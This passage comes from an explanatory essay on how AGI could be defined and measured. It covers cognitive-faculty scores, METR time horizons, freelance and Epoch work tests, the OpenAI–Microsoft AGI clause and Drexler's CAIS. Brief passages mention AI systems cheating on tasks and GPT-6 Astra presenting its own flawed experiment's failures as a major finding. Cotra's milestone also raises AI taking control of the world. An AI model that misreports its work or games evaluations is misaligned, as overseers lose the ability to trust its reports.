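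Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a model's strengths can hide its weaknesses. A model with a very long context window, the stretch of text it can attend to at once, may seem to remember last week's events because someone has pasted a record of them into the window. A search tool can likewise hide a poor memory for facts. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they require a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context.

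People keep notebooks too, so if notes and search were good enough for a project lasting months, it would be odd to insist that the machine had amnesia. But there is some evidence that notes lose a lot, since ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 when it had only its own notes to rely on.

### Nine perfect scores and a zero

Suppose a machine scores 100% in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term memory storage. Hendrycks and colleagues add the domain scores with equal weights, which gives the arithmetic mean, 90%. The geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, is zero because one score is zero. A weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest score, also gives zero.

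They discuss almost exactly this case. They write that a system that scores 90% but has no long-term storage would be "functionally impaired", and that the total could mislead people about it. They call their equal weights one of many reasonable choices and recommend publishing all ten scores alongside the total. But they also compare a mind to an engine that is only as good as its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores.

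Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, uses their engine argument against their total. He objects that an average lets strength in one domain make up for failure in another, and he replaces it with a family of averages:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

Each s is a domain score, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity, it becomes the weakest-link rule. With p = 0.5, the machine with nine perfect scores and a zero gets 81%, because the square roots of its scores average 0.9, and 0.9 squared is 0.81. Fourati's coherence score is the average of M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1.

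Here is how the rules treat three imaginary machines:

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Weakest link | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 0 | 90% | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| Nine domains at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 10% | 77% |
| All ten domains at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Unlike the arithmetic mean, the coherence score separates the first machine from the third. It also more than doubles, rising by 41 points, when the weakest domain goes from 0% to 10%. Fourati sees this kind of sensitivity as a merit, because a small improvement to a bottleneck can matter a lot. But a domain score of 10% may mean only that a grader awarded one point out of ten, and a measure that changes so much on one such judgement is fragile.

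Applied to the published scores, the coherence measure gives GPT-4 7% and GPT-5 24%. Fourati started from a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the current figure. He also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, though the true value is zero because GPT-5 scores zero on memory storage. He gets 16% by replacing that zero with a tiny positive number to keep the formula from breaking down, and making the number a thousand times smaller would halve the result. The coherence measure is much less sensitive to this substitution. With a true zero, GPT-5 would still score about 22%.

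He thinks even 24% is generous because each domain score is itself a sum of narrower scores. GPT-5 gets 7 out of 10 for reasoning despite a zero for adaptation, and a weighted geometric mean within that domain would reduce its 70% to 19%. The same calculation would reduce its scores for vision, hearing and speed to nearly zero.

Fourati cites GPT-5's results on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles as outside support for the 24% score. The Pro version scored 18% and another version about 10%, both closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak evidence because the puzzle results and the 24% score measure different things. ARC-AGI-2 is also a poor check on balance across faculties, since a small model has since scored over 80% on it while failing almost completely at ARC-AGI-3.

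All these rules give 100% only when every domain is at 100%, so they set the same threshold for AGI but differ in how far away they put it. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the arithmetic mean rose by 30 points, leaving 43 to go. At the same pace, the rest would take about one and a half times as long as the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did. The coherence score rose by 17 points, leaving 76, which would take about four and a half times as long.

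Choosing between the rules requires guessing how many tasks need each faculty. If only a tenth of the things we want done require long-term memory, the machine with nine perfect scores can do the other 90%, and the arithmetic mean is about right. If everything requires it, the weakest-link rule is right. Memory is probably closer to the second case, since most jobs build on earlier days' work, while judging musical notes is surely closer to the first. No single formula can suit both faculties, and a better measure would require knowing which tasks need which faculties.

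### DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Google DeepMind's approach avoids reducing general intelligence to a single number. Its forerunner, the company's 2023 Levels of AGI scheme, rated systems on a grid of performance against breadth, with performance levels set by percentiles of human ability. The grid made it easy to describe a system as broad but weak, or strong but narrow, without specifying which abilities a general system must have.

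The 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues supplies the list. Eight basic faculties come first:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge of one's own thinking and the ability to monitor it
- executive functions, such as planning, holding back an impulse and switching approach

Problem solving and social cognition are composite faculties, which require several of the basic ones to work together.

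Evaluators first give the system many tasks for each faculty, of varied format and difficulty. They keep the tasks private so that nobody can train on them, and an independent party audits the tasks and results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the evaluators work out what percentage of the people the system beats on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

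Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any faculty would probably struggle with some real situations, and that one above the median on all ten would probably do well in many. They also describe a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, which could match almost anyone in the sample. A profile shows which faculties a system lacks, but a yes-or-no verdict still requires a rule for combining the scores. These examples most naturally suggest a weakest-link rule, under which a system must reach the median on every faculty.

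The choice of faculties can also matter as much as the formula. Hendrycks and colleagues divide memory into three domains, worth 30% of the total. DeepMind lists one memory faculty and treats the split between short-term and long-term memory as a feature of human brains that machines need not share. If one averages GPT-5's three memory scores into one domain and weights the resulting eight domains equally, the arithmetic mean rises from 57% to 65%, the geometric mean from zero to 58%, and the coherence score from 24% to about 58%. The two stricter measures depend more on where the boundaries between domains fall, because they penalize a zero heavily and averaging the memory scores removes it.

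Psychologists' categories allow for different ways of dividing up mental abilities. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) divides the abilities of language models into 14 domains and 91 subskills. Under a weakest-link rule, splitting an ability into finer parts can never raise the score and will often lower it.

DeepMind's paper profiles only hypothetical systems. Existing tests were particularly weak on learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, so in March 2026 Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition to design new ones, with $200,000 in prizes and results due on 1 June. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, the blogger zxsimon, one of the winners in the executive functions track, describes the kind of test the competition produced.

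In the first of the two sets of games, the player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that will produce them, and the goal changes halfway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, once spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake" but that it had to finish what it had started, and it kept building. The second set involves battles between creatures whose strengths the player must discover. Five human testers found these games trivial, while some frontier models had trouble with them. Five testers can show that a game is easy for some people, but they are far from the representative sample that DeepMind's profiles require.

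### Human factors in machines

CHC theory describes how people differ from one another. Under the theory, someone who scores higher than other people on one memory test will probably do so on another. The theory does not directly describe the working parts of any one mind, and it gives no reason to expect the same pattern in something with a different design. A calculator can store a long string of digits perfectly, but we wouldn't infer from this that it can follow a film well.

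Reaction time in people, for example, reflects something about the nervous system, but a chatbot's reaction time depends partly on its servers and network connection. For this reason, Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their list of faculties and recommend measuring it separately. Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a tenth of general intelligence, and GPT-5 loses seven points for it, as many as it would lose for lacking most mathematical ability.

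Identifying the factors in machines would require running the analysis on a population of machines. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024, by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac and by Richard Ren and colleagues, which found that many abilities of AI systems correlate strongly with the amount of computing used in training. So machines' abilities rise together, as people's do. But a bigger training run improves nearly every ability at once, which alone could produce the correlation even if working memory and reasoning were not separate factors in machines.

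*AwarenessBench* (2026) compares language models with people on a set of cognitive functions. Models beat all three human groups on nine functions (69.2% of them), but lagged in metacognition and self-awareness. The average spread of scores was 45.27 points for the models and 9.44 for the human groups. This is consistent with the suspicion that a high score on one faculty may predict less about the others in a machine than in a person, but does not establish it, because the human figures are group averages, which smooth out differences between individuals. A benchmark of a few functions also cannot show which factors, if any, explain the models' scores.

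Hendrycks and colleagues answer that humans are the only existing example to work from, and that testing narrow abilities one at a time makes it harder for a system to get by on a workaround. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They concede that some parts of human cognition probably will not matter for machines, and point out that machines already have abilities people lack, such as perceiving with lidar, which measures distances with laser light.

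I think these answers justify using the list to describe the target, because we can aim for "everything people can do" with any design, but they don't justify the shortcuts that psychologists take with people.

A psychologist can test a few narrow abilities and infer the rest, because decades of data show that mental abilities are correlated in people. Anyone testing a machine has to check far more abilities directly.

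### Whose ability sets the bar

"Human-level" could refer to the median person, an expert, the best person at each task, or anyone at all. Hendrycks and colleagues choose the well-educated adult as their standard and explicitly rule out a machine that combines the knowledge of all educated people. They say a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area. Many graduates would fall short of that, probably on calculus or on recalling exactly what they were told a week earlier.

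DeepMind's baseline is lower and easier to measure. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have completed at least upper secondary education, roughly an American high-school diploma. They want a wide range of people who also have the knowledge and skills that adults usually need schooling to develop. They criticize earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI for lacking solid comparisons with human performance. That criticism applies to GPT-5's 57% score, which depends on a grader's idea of what an educated adult can do.

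Even requiring a machine to exceed the human median on all ten faculties is more demanding than it sounds. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The faculties are related, so the real share is larger, but it would still be only one in eleven if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair. A machine that scored just above the median on all ten would have more even abilities than most of the people it was compared with.

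A deaf mathematician is a hard case for any rule that requires every faculty. She would lose most of the points for auditory processing, and a rule that scores people by their weakest ability would put her near zero, yet nobody would say she lacks general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors, and the same reasoning seems to apply to hearing. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, which seems right. Evaluators would then have to interpret a low perception score before counting it against a machine.

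Experts make a poor baseline for this definition because no one is an expert in everything, so a machine that matched the best specialist in each field would far exceed any individual. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a machine to match the best score in the sample on every faculty, but they object that this score depends on who happens to be in the sample and that its uncertainty is hard to estimate.

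### From faculties to real tasks

A person who passed every test on either list would almost certainly be employable, but that inference is much less secure for machines. zxsimon points out that psychologists have decades of evidence connecting people's test results with success at work, while little such evidence exists for language models. The less a test resembles the task of interest, the weaker the connection is likely to be. zxsimon acknowledges that the winning games don't closely resemble real work or show that a model's results hold up when the prompt changes.

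The two lists can help predict where a machine will fail, but they don't show that a machine with every faculty can do every task. A machine that cannot plan will probably fail at long projects, and one that misreads people will do badly in a negotiation. Burnell and colleagues make this argument, and admit that researchers still need to demonstrate the connections by experiment. But a machine with every faculty might reason well and remember well, and still not use its memory when its reasoning needs it. Tests of the composite faculties partly address this problem, because they measure several abilities at once. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar point about their own tests, many of which already mix abilities. Following a film, for example, requires sight, hearing and working memory.

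A machine may also have an ability but use it unreliably. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can give very different results when it repeats a task, especially one with many steps. If a system gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete a 50-step task correctly only about 36% of the time. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark aimed at this problem. Its 544 prompts test whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time, and a public contest offers $50,000 for tasks that models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

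A profile of faculties shows what a system can do but not what it tends to do, such as how much risk it takes or how it usually tackles a problem. These propensities also affect the results of its work. Burnell and colleagues want separate tests for them, and say that anyone deploying a system in a particular job should test it on that job from start to finish. Hendrycks and colleagues do not claim to predict automation. They distinguish AGI from "replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, and they expect that some strategically important kinds of AI could arrive before or after AGI.

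## General intelligence as the ability to do human work

Employers care whether the work gets done and rarely test the mental faculties of the people they hire. Economic criteria for AGI apply the same standard to machines. A machine with no long-term memory would meet such a criterion if it could do the jobs anyway. The criteria differ in how much human work a machine must do, how well it must do it, and whether it must actually do the work or only be able to.

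### From Nilsson's jobs to a world without people

Nils Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do the jobs that people do for pay, is the most lenient. Nilsson proposed it in 2005 in *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* He would track progress by the fraction of jobs that machines can do acceptably. Bookkeeping would count if a machine could keep accounts as well as a mediocre bookkeeper, without needing a bookkeeper to correct it.

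Nilsson wanted a single system that could learn any of thousands of jobs, as a new employee does. He didn't want engineers to raise the fraction by writing a special program for each job. But his measure doesn't distinguish between these approaches, because a thousand narrow programs would score well, while an educable machine that nobody had yet trained would score zero.

OpenAI's 2018 charter requires better performance on a smaller share of the work. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If "most" means more than half, an AI that outperformed people at 60% of valuable work and was useless at the rest would qualify. A tool that lets an accountant serve twice as many clients would not, because the accountant is still in charge.

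The policy writer Dean Ball said that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 met this definition. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at the evaluation group METR, disagreed in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, because people do useful things that the model could not, such as running a vending machine at a profit. One failure can't refute a claim about "most" work, but Cotra attributed this one to AI agents being worse than people at learning on the job and at flexible long-term memory, which would hurt them in almost any long project. *Intelligence*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, calls the charter too vague to apply, partly because it doesn't specify how to treat a system that beats people only over short periods.

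Transformative AI is defined by its effects, without reference to human ability. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, introduced the term in 2016 for AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020, Cotra defined it quantitatively as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. At 3% growth a year the economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it would double in under three. A few narrow systems that excelled at chip design, energy and drug discovery might achieve this without being general. A general machine that could do any job would hardly affect growth if it cost twice as much as the person it replaced.

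The surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a forecasting research group, have the strictest wording about human work. They define high-level machine intelligence as achieved when unaided machines can accomplish "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Grace and colleagues tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider whether machines could do the tasks, not whether people would adopt them. A machine that beat people at 99% of tasks would not meet this definition, and neither would one that was better at everything but more expensive. Full automation of labour applies the same test to occupations, requiring that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Neither definition requires a single machine, so a separate specialised machine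 for each task would be enough.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in the 2023 survey, the median date for full automation of labour was almost seventy years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence. The respondents evidently did not treat the two definitions as nearly equivalent.

Cotra's own milestone is a completely self-sufficient AI population. She means AI systems, together with the chips, factories, power stations and robots they depend on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. At first the systems might fit more copies on the same hardware by making their code more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make silicon wafers from it, etch the wafers into chips, and construct new buildings and power sources, while repairing what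 they already had. Over a longer period they would have to find substitutes for materials that ran short and prepare for dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

AI that could run a chip factory, but had no robots to maintain the power grid, would probably not count as self-sufficient. Cotra concedes that it might find a creative workaround, and that there could be years when nobody is sure how replaceable the last few human workers are. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach this milestone within ten years. She chose it because an AI that killed everyone before becoming self-sufficient would destroy itself too. But as she says, AI could take control of the world while still relying on people for physical work, so the milestone could come too late to serve as a warning.

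### Measuring work by the clock

Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, defined general intelligence relative to a length of time in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023). He calls a system a t-AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who are given time t to do the task. A one-minute AGI has to answer questions about a short passage or look up a fact. A one-hour AGI has to sit exams, write short articles and diagnose patients, and a one-day AGI has to negotiate business deals and review scientific papers. A one-month AGI has to be able to found a company or write a large piece of software. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI could do practically everything, because people can nearly always break a longer project into parts that don't require anyone to keep the whole project in mind.

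METR measures something similar, which it calls the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it works. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it is a two-hour task. METR then runs the AI six times on each task, checks for cheating and fits a curve of this form:

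chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b describes how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported METR's latest results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Public models had reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The best figure in March 2025 was about an hour. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Twenty-seven hours is about three and a half eight-hour days, though some press coverage described it as a working week.

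METR needed the new tasks because models had outgrown the old ones. On the old set, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Most of the human times for the harder set are estimated rather than measured, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that errors in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error of that size, the true horizon behind the 27-hour figure could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The level of the horizon, which a success criterion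 depends on, is therefore less certain than the trend.

A steady doubling time for AI time horizons may not mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty rose with length. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

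A model with a 27-hour horizon is not a 27-hour AGI in Ngo's sense. Ngo's criterion covers most cognitive tasks and requires the system to beat most experts, whereas METR tests mainly technical work and counts a task as done if the result passes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. It also likens its human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and someone who has worked on it for a year would often be much faster. Finally, METR chooses tasks that a computer can score, and AI performance dropped substantially when people graded the work as a whole instead.

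Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises the many people who post METR's chart as a sign that AI will soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. METR also warns against reading the chart this way, and in November it added some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's staff to score. The staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models also fell short of people at grading philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the evaluation task, whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. But METR has too few such tasks to show how fast models are improving at them.

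### How often the machine has to succeed

None of the economic criteria specifies a success rate, and the choice matters a great deal. METR's results for GPT-5, from August 2025, are a convenient example because they include both of its usual thresholds. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives them as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. These two numbers fix the curve (b is about 0.81), so one can extend it to stricter requirements:

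| Required success rate | GPT-5's time horizon | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 25 minutes | METR |
| 90% | about 9 minutes | calculated from the curve |
| 99% | about 30 seconds | calculated from the curve |

The last row is only an extrapolation. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Still, the same model on the same tests can handle two-hour tasks or only half-minute tasks, depending on how much failure an employer will accept. METR says the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. If the ratio between the two horizons is about the same for the best current models as it was for GPT-5, their 27 hours at 50% would be about five hours at 80%.

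On tasks near its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. A 50% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on each task. An employer who learned which tasks GPT-5 reliably completes could get good work out of it.

The success rate an employer needs also depends on how long checking takes. If a task takes a person two hours, an AI gets it right half the time, and each check takes ten minutes, then checking the AI's work and redoing the failures takes 70 minutes on average (10 + half of 120), which saves 50 minutes. If the check takes an hour, it saves no time. Programmers can often check work quickly by running tests, which may be part of why AI spread so quickly in software. But an AI whose every result needs checking is not "highly autonomous", so a model could be very useful at a 50%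 success rate and still not meet the definition of general intelligence in OpenAI's charter.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks how well agents do the company's own research. They finish 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). This suggests that agents have a 50% horizon of two or three hours on OpenAI's real research, about a tenth of METR's figure for the best public models.

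The gap is wider at 80% success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google, which Faisal summarises as horizons of about 16 and nine minutes. The horizons Naam extrapolated from METR's chart for matching models were 33 and 41 times as long. METR did not measure these longer horizons itself. Naam estimated them by converting scores on a general index of AI ability into METR's units. He also discusses the objection that staff may delegate some impossible tasks. Even if these problems explain a good part of the gap, real research seems to be much harder for AI than tidy tasks of the same length.

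### Freelance projects and Epoch's own work

Giving the AI the job itself avoids converting between tests and jobs. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) does this with 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. A professional had already done each project for pay, in a median time of 11.5 hours. The AI gets the same brief and files. Human judges compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

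The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. The judges found that 45.6% of the failures were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Thirteen months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work and got what looks like the opposite result. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the requirements for human employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra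 at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with six models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, but no model met the full standard on any task.

So the same model, in the same month, could do 41% of one set of real work and none of another. Arithmetic partly explains the difference. Suppose ten tasks have ten requirements each. A model that meets eight requirements on every task scores 80% but finishes none of them, while a model that meets every requirement on eight tasks and none on the other two also scores 80% but has automated eight tasks. Epoch's models resemble the first case. Hong and colleagues warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automation, since the unmet requirements may be the hard ones.

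The two tests also use different standards. A freelancer works from a brief that contains most of what a stranger needs, while Epoch's employees know what the organisation has published and what its readers expect. When Fable 5.1 designed a chart from examples of Epoch's style, it included far too much, whereas a staff designer's chart was clean and simple. In the November test, two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. If Epoch had held the models to a contractor's standard throughout, the two tests' results might have been more similar.

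Research also depends more on knowing whether a result is worth anything. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and limited their text so tightly that they couldn't return an answer in 22% of the runs. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models. A careful employee would have noticed the mistake and run the experiment again.

Epoch's sample is small, and the October version covered only five kinds of task. A model with a 41.3% chance at each would fail all five about 7% of the time, so bad luck could explain the result, though it's unlikely. Epoch had also removed an easier task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on its first attempt. Removing the tasks AI can do leaves only those it can't, so AI will keep failing such a test.

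### When money depended on the definition

The meaning of AGI once had financial consequences in a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. In a 2023 description of its structure, OpenAI said that its board would decide when it had reached AGI, as defined in its charter, and that such a system would be "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft". Microsoft had invested billions of dollars, but its access to OpenAI's most valuable technology depended on how OpenAI's board applied a vague definition, and OpenAI stood to gain from deciding that it had reached AGI.

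The Information reported in December 2024 that the two companies had privately agreed on a more definite criterion, under which OpenAI would have reached AGI when it developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that its early investors were entitled to receive. The figure does not appear in the companies' joint statements. Like Huang's criterion of a billion-dollar business, a profit threshold is easy to check but is a poor proxy for general intelligence, because a machine that could do every job might earn very little if competitors sold the same thing.

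In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The companies didn't say in the announcement who would sit on the panel or what test it would use.

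The panel never had to meet. In April 2026 the companies announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. By September, Brockman could speak of an AGI era without affecting the contract.

The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers, so the change doesn't prove that a workable definition is impossible. But they had good lawyers and a lot of money at stake, and they still chose to use dates instead of a criterion.

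### Changing baskets, unused machines and physical work

The set of tasks that counts as "economically valuable work" changes as machines take over parts of it. In 1800 most American workers farmed. Machines now do most of what those workers did, so if tasks are weighted by their value in 1800, machines have long outperformed people at most valuable work, yet no one considers farm machinery close to AGI. If tasks are instead weighted by their current value, the share at which a machine outperforms people can fall because the machine lowers prices. Suppose people spend $60 on office work and $40 on care. An AI then learns to do all the office work at a tenth of the price, and people buy twice as much of it. They now spend $12 on office work and still spend $40 on care. The AI outperformed people at 60% of valuable work when it arrived but only 23% afterwards, although its abilities did not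 change.

Goldfeder and colleagues make the related objection that nobody can assess the charter's definition because the set of tasks to test keeps growing. Fixing the set at a stated date would solve both problems, but after some decades the criterion would measure the ability to do obsolete jobs.

Testers also disagree about which tasks to include. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that benchmarks shouldn't choose fields by their share of the economy, since AI affects some fields much more than others. Their own benchmark has 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and quantitative trading, and leaves out government and real estate. That selection is sensible for comparing the strongest models, but it would be a bad way to decide whether a machine can do most human work, because a machine is most likely to fail in the fields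 AI affects least.

The criteria also differ on whether unused ability counts. AI Impacts asks only about feasibility, so a machine that could do every job would qualify even if every government banned it. Karnofsky's definition requires the economic change to happen, and Cotra's milestone similarly requires the AI to already have the robots and factories it needs, which she considers an advantage. She expects companies to automate the making of AI within a couple of years of being able to, and says that anyone who doubts this disagrees with her about the future, not about words. Her argument is persuasive for software and chip design, which firms are already trying to automate, but less so for mines and power stations, which her milestone also includes. She does suggest, though, that AI companies could take over the slower parts of the supply chain themselves.

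Even if a definition requires an AI to do only "most" human work, whether the AI meets it can depend on whether physical work counts. Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home?* (2020) that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. An AI that did all of these jobs perfectly, but no other work, would do just under half of the country's paid work, measured by wages. It would probably exceed half if the computer tasks in other jobs, such as a nurse's record-keeping, were included. The definition in OpenAI's charter does not exclude physical work, whereas Ngo's covers only cognitive tasks.

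Three imaginary cases pull the criteria apart:

| Case | OpenAI's charter | Transformative AI | High-level machine intelligence | Self-sufficient AI population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does all computer work better and more cheaply than people, but no physical work | Borderline | Probably | No | No |
| AI can do every task better and more cheaply, but no one may use it | Yes, if ability is enough | No | Yes | No |
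| AI runs its own mines, factories and power stations, but is worse than people at teaching, cooking and comedy | Unclear | Probably | No | Yes |

The third case makes these criteria hard to rank from weak to strict. Cotra's milestone seems the most extreme, but an AI population could reach it while people were still better at much of the work they pay one another to do.

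## Building a general system from specialised parts

Under some economic criteria for AGI, a collection of narrow machines would qualify if together they did enough of the work. Modularisation means reaching broad ability by combining components that each cover part of the range. It is attractive because engineers already know how to build and test narrow systems. But to be general, the combined system also needs a way to choose the right component for each task and to cope when no component fits.

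### Three meanings of "modular"

When psychologists call the mind modular, they usually mean that it has distinct faculties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that perception and language work like this. Each of Fodor's modules handles one kind of input, runs automatically, and cannot use most of what the rest of the mind knows. Part of his evidence comes from optical illusions such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal even after you have measured them. But Fodor thought that deciding what to believe is not modular, because almost any fact could be relevant to any question. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, went further in *The Society of Mind* (1986), where he described the whole mind as made of simple agents that have no minds of their own. When a child builds a tower, a "builder" agent activates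 other agents that find a block, pick it up and put it down.

Specialisation can also occur inside a single trained network. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small routing network sends each fragment of text to a few of many sub-networks, called experts. If the router selects 4 experts out of 2,000, only 0.2% of them process that fragment, so a very large model can use relatively little computation. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes a translation system whose designers used this method to increase its capacity about a thousandfold. The designers did not assign specialities to the experts, but during training each came to specialise in some peculiar aspect of grammar or meaning. Cognitive architectures such as Soar and ACT-R also divide work among internal parts, but people design the division. A 2016 review that Drexler cites counted 84 of these architectures,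 49 of them still in development.

Drexler proposes a looser arrangement, in which separate programs provide services and other programs route work between them. Each program can run alone, and different companies may own them. He offers the translation system's experts as evidence that broad ability comes from dividing labour among specialists. I think this evidence is weak, because a service has to be useful to people and programs it wasn't built with, and an expert that handles some unusual feature of syntax is useless outside the network it trained with.

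### Comprehensive AI Services

Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, was replying to people who assumed that superintelligence would take the form of one powerful agent. He calls his alternative Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). A service performs a task for a client, which may be a person or another program. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. For any task that people value, some service could perform it.
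2. Developing a new service is itself a task, so a service could perform that too.
3. Services can also choose, combine and coordinate other services.
4. The whole collection can therefore extend itself to any task that people value. It is general, even if it contains no general agent.

Drexler says that the "comprehensive" in CAIS means much the same as the "general" in AGI. Rohin Shah's summary of Drexler's report attributes this generality mainly to a service that creates other services. A fixed set would always leave some tasks uncovered, but this service can fill the gaps as they appear.

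The argument depends on separating learning from doing. A person has to learn to translate and then translate with the same brain, but a translation program doesn't need to contain the system that trained it. Developers can collect data from many copies of a program, train an improved version elsewhere, test it and release it. Drexler's example is self-driving cars, whose developers can pool data from millions of miles of driving a day. He also allows a specialised service to have extensive knowledge. For example, a service that only translates might draw on deep knowledge of physics and history.

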